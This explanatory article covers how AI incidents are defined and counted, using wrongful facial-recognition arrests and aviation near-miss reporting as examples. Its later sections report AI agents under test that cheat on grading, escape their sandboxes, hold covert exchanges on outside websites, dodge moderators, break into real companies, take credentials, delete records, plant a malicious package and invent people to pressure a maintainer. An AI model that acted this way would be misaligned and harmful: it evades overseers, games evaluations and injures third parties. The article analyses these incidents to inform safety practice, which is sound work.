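# How AI incidents are classified, and why most do not become disasters

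## Background: AI systems, the parties responsible for them, and learning from accidents

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence (AI) system leads to harm. Such events are now common. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, had reached entry number 1697 by September 2026. In one of its newest entries that month, an AI note-taker put a false claim of drug use into an Australian patient's medical record. In another, a former police officer in California reportedly used a licence-plate camera network to track a woman he was seeing.

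### A wrongful arrest

In January 2026 police knocked on the door of Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer who was working at the home he shares with his parents in Southampton, England. They handcuffed him and held him for close to ten hours on suspicion of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. The journalists Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, traced the arrest to a face-matching search. Thames Valley Police had run footage of the burglar through software that compares faces, and it matched the footage to a police photograph of Choudhury. He said that the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had no beard. Police let him go at two in the morning. (They had his photograph only because of an earlier wrongful arrest, in 2021, after somebody attacked him on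 a night out.)

The AI system here is the face-matching software. Its *developer*, the party that built it, is a German company called Cognitec. The *deployer* is the party that puts a system into service. This could be either the Home Office, the British interior ministry, which bought the software for police across the country, or Thames Valley Police, who used it to investigate this burglary. The *user* is the person who operates a system or talks to it, in this case whoever ran the search. Choudhury was none of these. He never chose to deal with the software and could not opt out. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) sorted 962 entries in the AI Incident Database by who was harmed, and they put people in his position in a category called "public", separate from users.

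An incident can have several developers, because the AI Incident Database's editors count anyone who produced "either the parts or the whole" of a system as a developer. In its entry on Shaun Thompson, whom London's Metropolitan Police arrested in February 2024 after another reported false match, the database lists the force as both developer and deployer. It may be listed as developer only because the news reports named no supplier.

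### Models, chatbots and agents

The face-matching software is built around a machine-learning *model*, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Developers feed many example photographs through the function and adjust the settings until the outputs are right for most of them, rather than writing rules for telling faces apart. The finished model tends to work well on inputs that resemble the examples and less predictably on others, such as a blurred face turned away from the camera. When it makes a mistake, even its developers usually can't trace the mistake to a particular line of code.

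The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) from the ACLU, a US civil liberties group, describes how face-matching software works. It was filed on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber whom police arrested in 2024 after a face match. The software turns a new photograph into a string of numbers, called a "template". It compares this template with the stored template of every face in a database, gives each pair a similarity score, and returns a list of the closest candidates. In Dillon's case, the investigating officer wrote down "a 93% match". The score measures how close two templates are. It is easily mistaken for a 93% chance of having the right man, but it contains no information about how many other people would have scored as high.

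The British police database holds around 19 million photographs. If only one stranger's photograph in a million scored above the cut-off for a given suspect, a search would return about 19 strangers. If the culprit had never had a police photograph taken, every face on the list would belong to someone innocent. British police guidance therefore treats a match as intelligence, not fact.

A *chatbot* is an AI system that answers people in written or spoken language. It uses a language model, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further to give useful replies. Most of a chatbot's mistakes are in what it says. For example, Richards and colleagues mention a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. Such mistakes usually cause harm only if someone believes them and acts on them.

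That step can disappear with an *AI agent*, an AI system that takes many actions in sequence, such as running code or using websites. Typically a language model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model, which proposes the next action. The loop runs until the task is finished or something stops it. An agent with a password and an internet connection can therefore change or damage other people's computers while no one is reading its output.

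Developers try to find out what a system will do before it can affect anyone. They run it in a *test environment*, a setting they intend to keep separate from the real world. For a face-matching system, this can be a folder of photographs of people whose identities the testers already know. For an agent, it might be a mock company network with invented files and accounts, on machines that should have no outside connection. An attack on the mock company harms nobody while the separation holds, but if someone has left a connection open, the same commands can reach a real company's machines.

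*Misalignment* means model behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. Read literally, the definition covers every wrong answer, including false face matches, but people mostly use the word for cases like the deleted tests, where a capable system pursues something that nobody asked for. In misuse, the problem is what the user wants the system to do. In the Californian licence-plate case, the cameras apparently did just what the officer wanted. Some cases are harder to classify because developers and users can want different things. A model that refuses a user's dangerous request, for instance, departs from what the user intended but behaves as its developer intended.

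### Why aviation records near misses

Aviation has collected reports of failures for much longer, including failures that hurt nobody. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 approaching Washington Dulles airport, flew into the western slope of Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crash prompted calls for terrain warning equipment, clearer air traffic communications and voluntary, confidential safety reporting.

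The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the TWA crew's decision to descend to a chart that showed the altitude restrictions badly and to confusion over air traffic terminology. Its investigators also learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same fate on the same approach six weeks earlier, as NASA later recounted in its safety newsletter. The United pilots realised after landing how close they had come and told their company, which put out a cautionary notice, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. This discovery led to the demand for reporting, because it showed that someone in the industry had known of the danger before the TWA crew flew into the mountain.

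By 2016, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had operated continuously for forty years. Some of its alerts concern mundane problems, such as ambiguous taxiway signs at a Louisiana airport. The system collects reports of *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not, because they often have the same causes as crashes and the people who know most about them are still alive to describe what happened. Confidentiality matters because pilots who expect punishment have good reason not to report them.

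Aviation also has separate words for the two kinds of event. According to Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, whereas an incident substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out, but an accident if it burns them first. Writers on AI did not keep this distinction. An AI "incident" usually involves actual harm, and definitions differ on whether near misses count.

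### The founding of the AI Incident Database

*When AI Systems Fail* was the launch announcement of the AI Incident Database (AIID), in November 2020. Its author, the machine-learning engineer Sean McGregor, started the project with the support of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups. The founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), makes the case in terms of memory: AI developers had no shared record of what had gone wrong, and so companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. At launch the collection held more than 1,000 reports of harms and near-harms, according to Partnership on AI's *Tracking When AI Systems Fail*. (Several reports can describe one incident, so the number of incidents was smaller.)

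McGregor's second model, besides aviation, was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list in which computer security specialists give every known software weakness a fixed identifier so that everyone can refer to the same one. AIID incidents have numbers for the same reason. McGregor imagined a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. The officer searches for "translate" and finds incident 72, in which software turned a man's "good morning" into "attack them" and police arrested him. The company can't rule out such errors, but it can clearly label the text as a machine translation.

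The announcement cited a person killed by a self-driving car, a stock market "flash crash" and a wrongful arrest in 2019 after a facial recognition error. Such arrests have continued since then, so publishing a failure evidently does not ensure that other police forces will learn from it. The ACLU complaint counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face matches, many of them after 2019, and Choudhury's arrest in England was another case.

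Part of the difficulty is that the AIID copied aviation's archive but has no equivalent of its investigators. Specialist teams examine air crashes and publish what they find. The AIID's editors work mainly from news stories, which, as Richards and colleagues point out, rarely contain enough technical detail for another developer to avoid the same fault. Since 2023 the editors have also recorded public responses from the companies and agencies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one when Richards and colleagues counted. The death involving the self-driving car was an exception. Because it was a transport accident, official investigators examined it, and a later researcher could identify twenty-four separate sources of risk from the published accounts. No comparable investigation followed Choudhury's arrest. An officer told him that facial recognition was already under strategic review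 and that there was no need to raise his case for wider organisational learning.

### Four questions about an incident

People who classify incidents may want to know whether an event counts as an incident, what caused it, how bad it was, or whether it could have been worse. The answer to one of these questions does not always indicate the answers to the others.

It is debatable whether Choudhury's arrest counts as an AI incident. Thames Valley Police deny that it was unlawful and say that it rested on the officers' own visual comparison, made after the software had produced its match. Someone who accepts this could argue that human judgement, not AI, led to the harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, nevertheless lists the arrest in its incident monitor, as *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrest in UK* (2026). The AIID's editors require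 even less, because their working definition, which *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses, only needs an AI system to be "implicated" in an alleged harm.

Classifying the arrest as an incident leaves its cause open. One possible cause is the algorithm. Research for the Home Office found that at certain settings it produced false positives for 4.0% of Asian faces and 0.04% of white faces, and the police conceded to Choudhury that bias in the technology may have contributed. Another possible cause is the police practice of keeping photographs of people they arrested but never charged. A third is the officers' failure to catch the error when they made their comparison.

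In the case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, the software may not have made a mistake. Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran the photograph on a bank fraud suspect's fake identity card through their face-matching software, which pointed to Lipps. Detectives in neighbouring Fargo wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had also submitted surveillance pictures of the suspect, as the Fargo police chief admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). If the card carried a picture of Lipps, the detectives drew the wrong conclusion from a correct match.

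Her case was also far worse than Choudhury's. She spent about six months in custody, compared with Choudhury's ten hours, though some of that time was while Tennessee authorities dealt with unrelated probation matters. By her account, she lost her home and her car. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes her suit for $10 million. The city denies her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). The quality of the face match does little to explain why the harms differed so much, so it makes sense that the AIID hosts one classification scheme for technical causes and a separate one for harms, as Paeth and colleagues describe.

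Whether an event could have been worse depends on what stopped it. Choudhury says the officers who came to interview him knew he was the wrong man once they compared him with the footage. Lipps could not pay a $100,000 bond and got out only after she and her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. The United flight in 1974 did no damage, but 92 people died on the same approach six weeks later.

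## What counts as an AI incident

People who agree on the facts of Choudhury's arrest may still disagree about whether it was an AI incident because they define the term differently. The AIID has one definition, and the OECD published another in 2024. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, a public collection, has a third.

### The three definitions

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and "where an AI system is implicated". The AIID's editors use the guide as their rulebook.

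The OECD's version is longer. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of four kinds of harm:

- (a) injury to people or harm to their health
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws on fundamental rights, labour rights and intellectual property
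- (d) harm to communities, property or the environment

AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes publicly known, amounts to "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis", and causes or could cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition. An earlier version, which appears in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), did not mention harm.

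| | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | A specific event or traceable episode | An event, a circumstance or a series of events | A sudden event that becomes public |
| The AI system's part | "Implicated" | Its development, use or malfunction leads to the harm, directly or indirectly | Not stated |
| Harm | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm of four kinds | Actual or potential harm |
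| Who or what suffers it | People, property, the environment | Individuals, groups, organisations, communities, society, the environment | Not stated |

The AIID's definition includes the word "alleged", so its editors don't have to establish that the harm happened. McGregor, Paeth and Lam explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) that the editors usually decide based on whether someone alleges that an event meets the criteria. The OECD definition doesn't include "alleged", so strictly speaking somebody has to decide that the harm was real. In practice, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) also depends on allegations, because it finds its cases in news reports.

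The AIAAIC wording doesn't mention AI, so on its own it would also cover events like a dam bursting. AIAAIC's submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, is for cases "driven by or relating to" such technology, which is a very loose connection. AIAAIC also asks for cases in which real or perceived secrecy about a system contributed to a public backlash. Paeth and colleagues describe a similar proposal by other researchers to collect "algorithmic troubles", events in which an algorithm makes people anxious about how it works.

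What counts as an AI incident also depends on how an AI system is defined. Atherton and McGregor include any machine capability that people commonly associate with human intelligence, such as prediction or perception, together with the sensors, databases and staff around it. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, deliberately leave the term open so that each organisation can choose its own definition. Their examples of harm involving an algorithmic system include the two Boeing 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. A record restricted to machine learning would exclude these crashes, because the aircraft's flight-control software followed fixed rules and was not trained on data.

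### The link between the system and the harm

Atherton and McGregor give editors a test for whether an AI system is "implicated" in a harm. The editor asks whether the same harm would probably have happened, in much the same way, without the system. Suppose a company's AI project exposes employees' data because somebody set the folder permissions wrongly. The same mistake would have exposed the data in a project without AI, so the leak stays out of the database.

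Choudhury's arrest passes the test. Without the match, the police would have had no apparent reason to knock on his door. The officers also compared the pictures themselves, but the arrest still counts because the system need not be the only cause or even the main one.

Hoffmann and Frase work with a similar test at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They require four elements for an *AI harm*:

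1. an entity, meaning a person, place or thing
2. a harm event or harm issue that the entity experiences (in a harm event the harm definitely occurred, while in a harm issue it reasonably could have)
3. a direct link from that harm to the consequences of a system's behaviour
4. an AI system

A direct link means a clear chain of events in which the harm would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi ran into a wall. The train used AI, but staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check, so Hoffmann and Frase do not count the crash as an AI harm. They do count the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's model had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised this one too late.

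*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) uses the term *chain of harm* for the sequence from a system's deployment to the harmful outcome. In Angela Lipps's case, the chain ran from the software's match, through the detectives' wrong assumption, to her months in custody. The case counts as an AI incident even if the match was correct, because CSET includes harm from systems that work as expected.

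The OECD's definition includes harm that an AI system causes "indirectly", but it doesn't say how indirect the harm can be. If an AI system's bad sales forecast leads a shop to close, and a former employee later falls ill from the stress, the forecast has arguably harmed someone's health indirectly. CSET requires a clear chain between the AI system and the harm, which would probably exclude the illness.

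All of these tests require guessing what would have happened otherwise. That is easy in Choudhury's case but much harder for a job applicant whom a ranking program put near the bottom, since a human recruiter might also have rejected her. Paeth and colleagues think this uncertainty is unavoidable. They expect gaps in the facts even where the law requires companies to report, because a system's logs may be incomplete or gone.

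CSET's annotators have applied the four elements to part of the AIID, which publishes the results in *CSETv1 Charts*. Of 16 incidents in law enforcement, 14 met CSET's definition of AI harm, compared with 6 of 15 in education and 7 of 15 in health and social work. The charts don't give reasons, so some of the rejected incidents may have lacked an AI system in CSET's sense rather than a clear link between the AI and the harm. The annotators sometimes couldn't distinguish AI from ordinary automation, and their instructions in the AIID let them answer "maybe" in those cases.

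### Development, misuse and harm by design

An AI system can cause harm before anyone has used it. Perset and Aranda give the example of a developer who infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary information. The OECD definition covers this case because it includes development. The AIID's editors would probably leave it out, since Atherton and McGregor warn them against recording an event merely because someone collected data to train AI. The case also fits poorly into Hoffmann's chain of harm, which starts at deployment.

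The AIID's editors normally exclude model errors that remain inside a test. But if an agent got out of its test environment into a real company's computers and did damage there, that would count as an incident.

Deliberate misuse counts under the OECD, AIID and CSET definitions, and nothing in AIAAIC's wording excludes it. The case of the Californian officer who reportedly tracked a woman through licence-plate cameras is therefore in scope, although the cameras did not malfunction. Some researchers used to write about "AI accidents", but Paeth and colleagues point out that this term nominally excludes intentional harm.

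Hoffmann uses the term *harm by design* for cases where both the developer and the user intend to cause harm. Her examples are "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-guided weapons. Read literally, the OECD definition would count a lawful strike on an enemy soldier with such a weapon as an incident, because the use of an AI system led to an injury. Most people probably don't want the word to cover that much. Hoffmann treats military systems separately and says the aim there is to limit harm to what is necessary rather than prevent all of it.

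### Harm that nobody can see

Hoffmann and Frase separate *tangible* harm, which a third party can observe and verify, from *intangible* harm, which usually can't be observed directly. Tangible harm includes a broken arm or lost income, while distress and damage to a reputation count as intangible even if they have visible consequences.

CSET's annotators agreed least often about intangible harm. In October 2020, an AI camera that a Scottish football club used to follow the ball during broadcasts kept mistaking a match official's bald head for the ball, and viewers missed the action. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might say the fans or the official suffered emotional distress. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced such disagreements among annotators but did not remove them.

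In their notes, Perset and Aranda interpret the OECD's four categories broadly, so that they cover much more than physical harm. They count psychological harm as harm to health. They place hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation under breaches of fundamental rights, but damage to a company's reputation under harm to property.

Atherton and McGregor accept most of the same harms but require an adverse consequence beyond what they call "ordinary friction". A chatbot outage that draws thousands of complaints isn't an incident unless it had some serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care. An invented court case in a lawyer's private draft isn't an incident either, but it becomes one when the lawyer files the document with a court.

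### Incidents, issues and variants

By 2022 the AIID's review queue had filled up with reports that described a danger but no event. McGregor and colleagues created a second category for them, the *issue*, which is an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. One example was a news story about an AI "prosecutor" in China that could reportedly press charges with 97% accuracy. They thought harm was inevitable, but it had not happened yet. In another example, researchers had shown that small changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software, but no one had exploited the weakness on a road.

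The OECD calls roughly the same thing a *hazard*, and the AIID's editors plan to align their term with it. For now the terms are easy to confuse, because the AIID counts a near miss as an incident, the OECD counts it as a hazard, and CSET counts it as a harm issue.

McGregor and colleagues also introduced the *variant*, a separate incident that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. They expected generative models to produce far more incidents than editors could write up individually. They also wanted large collections of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use as safety tests. Under the 2026 rules, editors who don't know which system was involved should normally link two cases as "related" instead of calling one a variant of the other.

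Editors at the AI Incident Database apply these categories using a growing set of rules, built up from past decisions, for accepting or rejecting reports. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that they need these rules because no clear line separates algorithms, intelligence and the harms they cause.

### When one incident ends and another begins

After editors agree that something is an incident, they still have to decide how many incidents it is. This is simple when a new report concerns an event that already has an entry. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, the AIID's editors attach the regulator's notice to the existing entry.

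The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is hard to define as a single incident. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, using a risk-prediction system that treated a second nationality as a warning sign. Paeth and colleagues could not establish exactly when the authority began using the faulty algorithm. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because some families fell deep into debt and many children went into foster care. The AI Incident Database (AIID) records the scandal as one incident, though it could also be recorded as thousands of separate harms to families.

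The AIID's dating rules avoid part of this problem. Editors date a long-running incident from the first documented harm, so they don't have to decide when it ended. The European Commission's reporting form asks for an end date but doesn't define it. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the end date could be the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

Repeated failures cause a different problem, because one fault in a popular system can hurt many unrelated people. If a chatbot answers ten million medical questions a week and gives dangerous advice once in every million answers, ten people will get dangerous advice each week. Paeth and colleagues found that reports of car crashes often lack the details needed to tell one failure from another, so investigators and editors group the reports. One AIID entry, for example, covers a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed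 more than a dozen fatal accidents.

Grouping can also lead to the same harm appearing twice. The AIID has entries for whole Russian disinformation campaigns and a separate one for a deepfake that targeted Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. Atherton and McGregor allow a campaign and an event within it to have their own entries if each is useful to people searching the database. Hoffmann still expects the database to undercount harms on balance. She noted in 2025 that its roughly 1,200 entries represented a larger number of separate harms.

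### Three difficult cases

If people used an app to turn ordinary photographs of five thousand women and girls into fake nudes, the case would be easy to classify. The OECD definition covers the distress as harm to health and the damage to reputations as a breach of rights. CSET calls such pictures an intangible AI harm, and AIAAIC could include the app as soon as the story became public.

It is less clear how many incidents to count. The OECD's definition includes a "series of events", so the pictures could together be one incident, but each picture is also an event that harmed someone. Each victim's case meets the AIID's definition of a variant. Yet Atherton and McGregor discourage separate entries for every image or target, and would add one only for a case such as a school where the pictures led to a well-documented police investigation. Their rule for combining harms into one entry is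 meant for coordinated campaigns, and thousands of strangers using the same app aren't coordinating. An editor could defend counting one incident, a handful or five thousand.

Suppose a retail chain uses software that predicts how many customers will come in and sets shifts to match. Nothing malfunctions, the forecasts are accurate and the chain saves money, but the workers learn their hours only a day in advance, sleep badly and lose pay in quiet weeks. Hoffmann calls this *integration harm*, an unintended consequence of putting a system into a particular setting.

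The OECD definition covers harm from the use of an AI system, even without a malfunction, and the lost sleep and lost pay could count as harm to health and property. Whether a complaint about labour rights qualifies may depend on local law, so the same schedule could be an incident in one country but not in another. The AIID's editors would look for an identifiable group of workers subject to consequential decisions, and would have to ask whether a manager with a spreadsheet would have produced much the same shifts. AIAAIC's definition fits worst because nothing sudden has happened, though a strike over the software might qualify the case as a controversy.

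Finally, suppose that students hand more and more of their work to chatbots and gradually learn less. Hoffmann mentions harm to education as a kind that incident databases can't easily capture, because it rarely appears as separate events. The AIID's editors would have no specific event to record, and AIAAIC's would have no sudden one. CSET's annotators would struggle to trace harm to any one student back to any one system. The OECD's wording could most easily include this case, since it covers a "circumstance" and harm to communities, but someone would still have to show that AI led to the decline.

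Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that the AIID was indexing diffuse harms to society as incidents. One example was a finding that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Under the 2026 rules, studies that report a pattern without identifiable events are classified as issues instead. A diffuse harm could therefore be very large and still add nothing to the incident count.

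### One definition or several

The first argument for a single definition is that it would make collections of incidents easier to compare. Hoffmann and Frase observed that the AIID and AIAAIC both showed steep growth but had substantially different totals, probably because they define incidents and collect cases differently. Researchers may therefore reach different conclusions depending on which collection they use, and be unable to explain the difference.

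Sidhu and colleagues also argue that conflicting definitions cause "genuine friction" once laws use them. A legal definition determines what a company must report and what it may be liable for, and a company that works in several countries has to reconcile all of their definitions. They say a database can use several taxonomies, the schemes for sorting incidents by cause or harm, without this problem because each is used to answer a different question.

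But people need definitions for different purposes. A regulator who requires a report of every near miss may get more reports than its staff can read, while a researcher looking for early warnings wants those same cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for instance, uses an "effects-based" working definition meant only for its own subject. Ideas of harm also vary with local law and custom. According to the OECD article *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's experts deliberated for more than 18 months and still left governments free to decide which incidents to address. Sidhu and colleagues themselves list standardisation as an open question, as well as how to check whether a definition is useful.

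CSET's approach seems the most workable compromise. Organisations share a few basic elements, adapt the rest to their own needs and document their changes so that others can translate between the results. To compare totals, they would also have to agree on how to count incidents. Even if two regulators adopted the OECD definition word for word, one could count a deepfake app as one incident and the other could count the same app as five thousand.

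## Near misses and hazards: failures that do little or no damage

Suppose a hospital chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, and a pharmacist spots the error before the patient takes any. The AIID's editors can count this near miss as an incident, while the OECD would call it a hazard. This difference affects how people describe the best-known AI failures of 2026, in which agents under test attacked the computers of outside organisations.

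### What the two words mean

Perset and Aranda define an *AI hazard* as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Every *near miss* fits this definition because it could have led to an incident, but many hazards are not near misses.

A near miss is an event, whereas a hazard can be a standing condition, such as a flaw in a system's design or in the setting where it runs. For example, a test network with an internet connection that someone forgot to close is a hazard even when no agent is running. If an agent uses the connection to try to break into a company and fails, that is a near miss. If the agent gets in and takes data, that is an incident.

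The definition sets no minimum probability, so people can disagree about what is "plausible". Perset and Aranda also define a *serious AI hazard* as one that could plausibly lead to death, comparably grave harm or a disaster. A near miss can therefore count as a serious hazard even if it hurts nobody.

Both ways of classifying near misses have a drawback. The OECD counts only actual harm as an incident, so it groups near misses with concerns about future harm. The AIID's editors class those concerns separately, as "issues", but they count near misses as incidents, so their total includes both deaths and events in which no one was hurt.

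### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running the agents to test how well several of its models could attack software, and had relaxed its usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work without internet access and mostly without contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, left each other messages on an internal service, and searched outside the company for answers to problems in the test that they could not solve. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the internal message service, of which 700 joined the attack.

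Most of the tasks they discussed there had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. It did not, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

The known damage is modest for an attack of that size. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, the passwords and keys its services use. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild the affected machines, replace the credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. OpenAI also says that some of its agents copied private test data into a public dataset.

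This was an incident under both definitions. The OECD counts financial harm to an organisation as harm to property, and Hugging Face plainly had costs. Yet at the end of July an entry in the OECD's own monitor, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), labelled it a hazard because there was "no indication of realized harm", although its summary mentions breaches at Hugging Face and at Modal, another cloud company. Three weeks later another entry, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), labelled it an incident. AI software wrote both explanations from news coverage, so the label may have changed because of differences in the articles rather than new facts about the breach.

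OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot". The term is slightly odd for a breach that did harm, but it makes sense if the company has a larger harm in mind. The agents had administrator-level access to parts of a platform from which developers download models. If they had altered those models, the damage could have spread to anyone who used them. An event can be an incident because of the harm it did and, arguably, also a near miss for a worse one.

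### The German wiki

Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents had turned a public website into another message board. The site, DSEwiki, was for German software developers and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the agents used the site to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests.

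A timeline by the programmer Simon Willison begins on 24 May, when agents started posting lists of links. A human moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they saw that a moderator was deleting pages, they began making backup copies. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst at the start of July.

The known harm is the misuse of somebody else's website and the work of cleaning it up. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) classifies this as an incident, citing harm to property and the disruption of an online community, but misdates the events to 2024. According to the statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed its part within a day of making the connection,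 but at the time it considered the wiki a case of misalignment like others it had already published. It said nothing publicly about the wiki until the researchers did.

The OECD label seems defensible, but only just. An AIID editor could reasonably decide that spam on a nearly abandoned site is just "ordinary friction". "Near miss" fits badly, because the agents did not come close to causing a larger harm. But their habit of using other people's websites as noticeboards is clearly a hazard, since people might depend on the next site.

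Volunteers have since looked for more of these noticeboards and traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds are a handful of posts, many lack independent confirmation, and the volunteers usually can't tell which company was running the agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers believe these agents, unlike the ones that attacked Hugging Face, had permission to use the web. If so, they could bother strangers without any failure in the test environment.

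### Four intrusions by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search the records of its own security tests. In these tests, a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments that an outside partner had built left the internet accessible. Claude models got into real organisations' systems four times.

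Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three it found:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
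- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked.

All four were incidents, because the models entered systems without permission and in at least two cases took data. But anyone relying on the victims to report harm would have missed these incidents. When Anthropic first contacted the three affected organisations, it could reach only two, and neither had noticed anything.

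Anthropic's researchers think the research model may have stopped by luck, although its decision to stop looks like a barrier that worked. When they restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it carried on attacking most of the time. The original run did little harm, but a small change in it could have led to more.

The open connection was a hazard in the OECD's sense before any model used it. Whether it was the only hazard depends on why the models behaved as they did. In July Anthropic thought the problem was closer to an operational failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. If that were the full explanation, closing the connection would remove the hazard. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. For example, when researchers edited the record to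 give Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, it still attacked, and it held back only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four intrusions. But closing the connection does not remove the hazard that a model with these tendencies poses in other settings.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem that July. It ran a security challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the agents did not need to escape any restrictions to get online. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

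In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment meant for dangerous files. AISI staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut down all the runs within an hour. The institute found no real-world harm, but it says that in several cases the agents nearly succeeded and that their failure depended on human vigilance.

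This is the clearest near miss of the four cases. It is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definitions and an incident under the AIID's. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* records that no harm was identified, yet also lists software developers, project maintainers and GitHub users as the parties allegedly harmed. (GitHub is the site that hosted the project.)

The OECD classification is less certain than it looks, though. The maintainer had to deal with invented people and reject a disguised attack. If a moderator's trouble with spam is enough to make the German wiki case an incident, it's hard to see why the maintainer's trouble shouldn't count too. AISI says that some of the actions had a limited real-world effect, in contained circumstances. People who want to call this a near miss have to set a minimum level of harm for incidents, and the wiki case may not meet it either.

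### Tens of thousands of episodes

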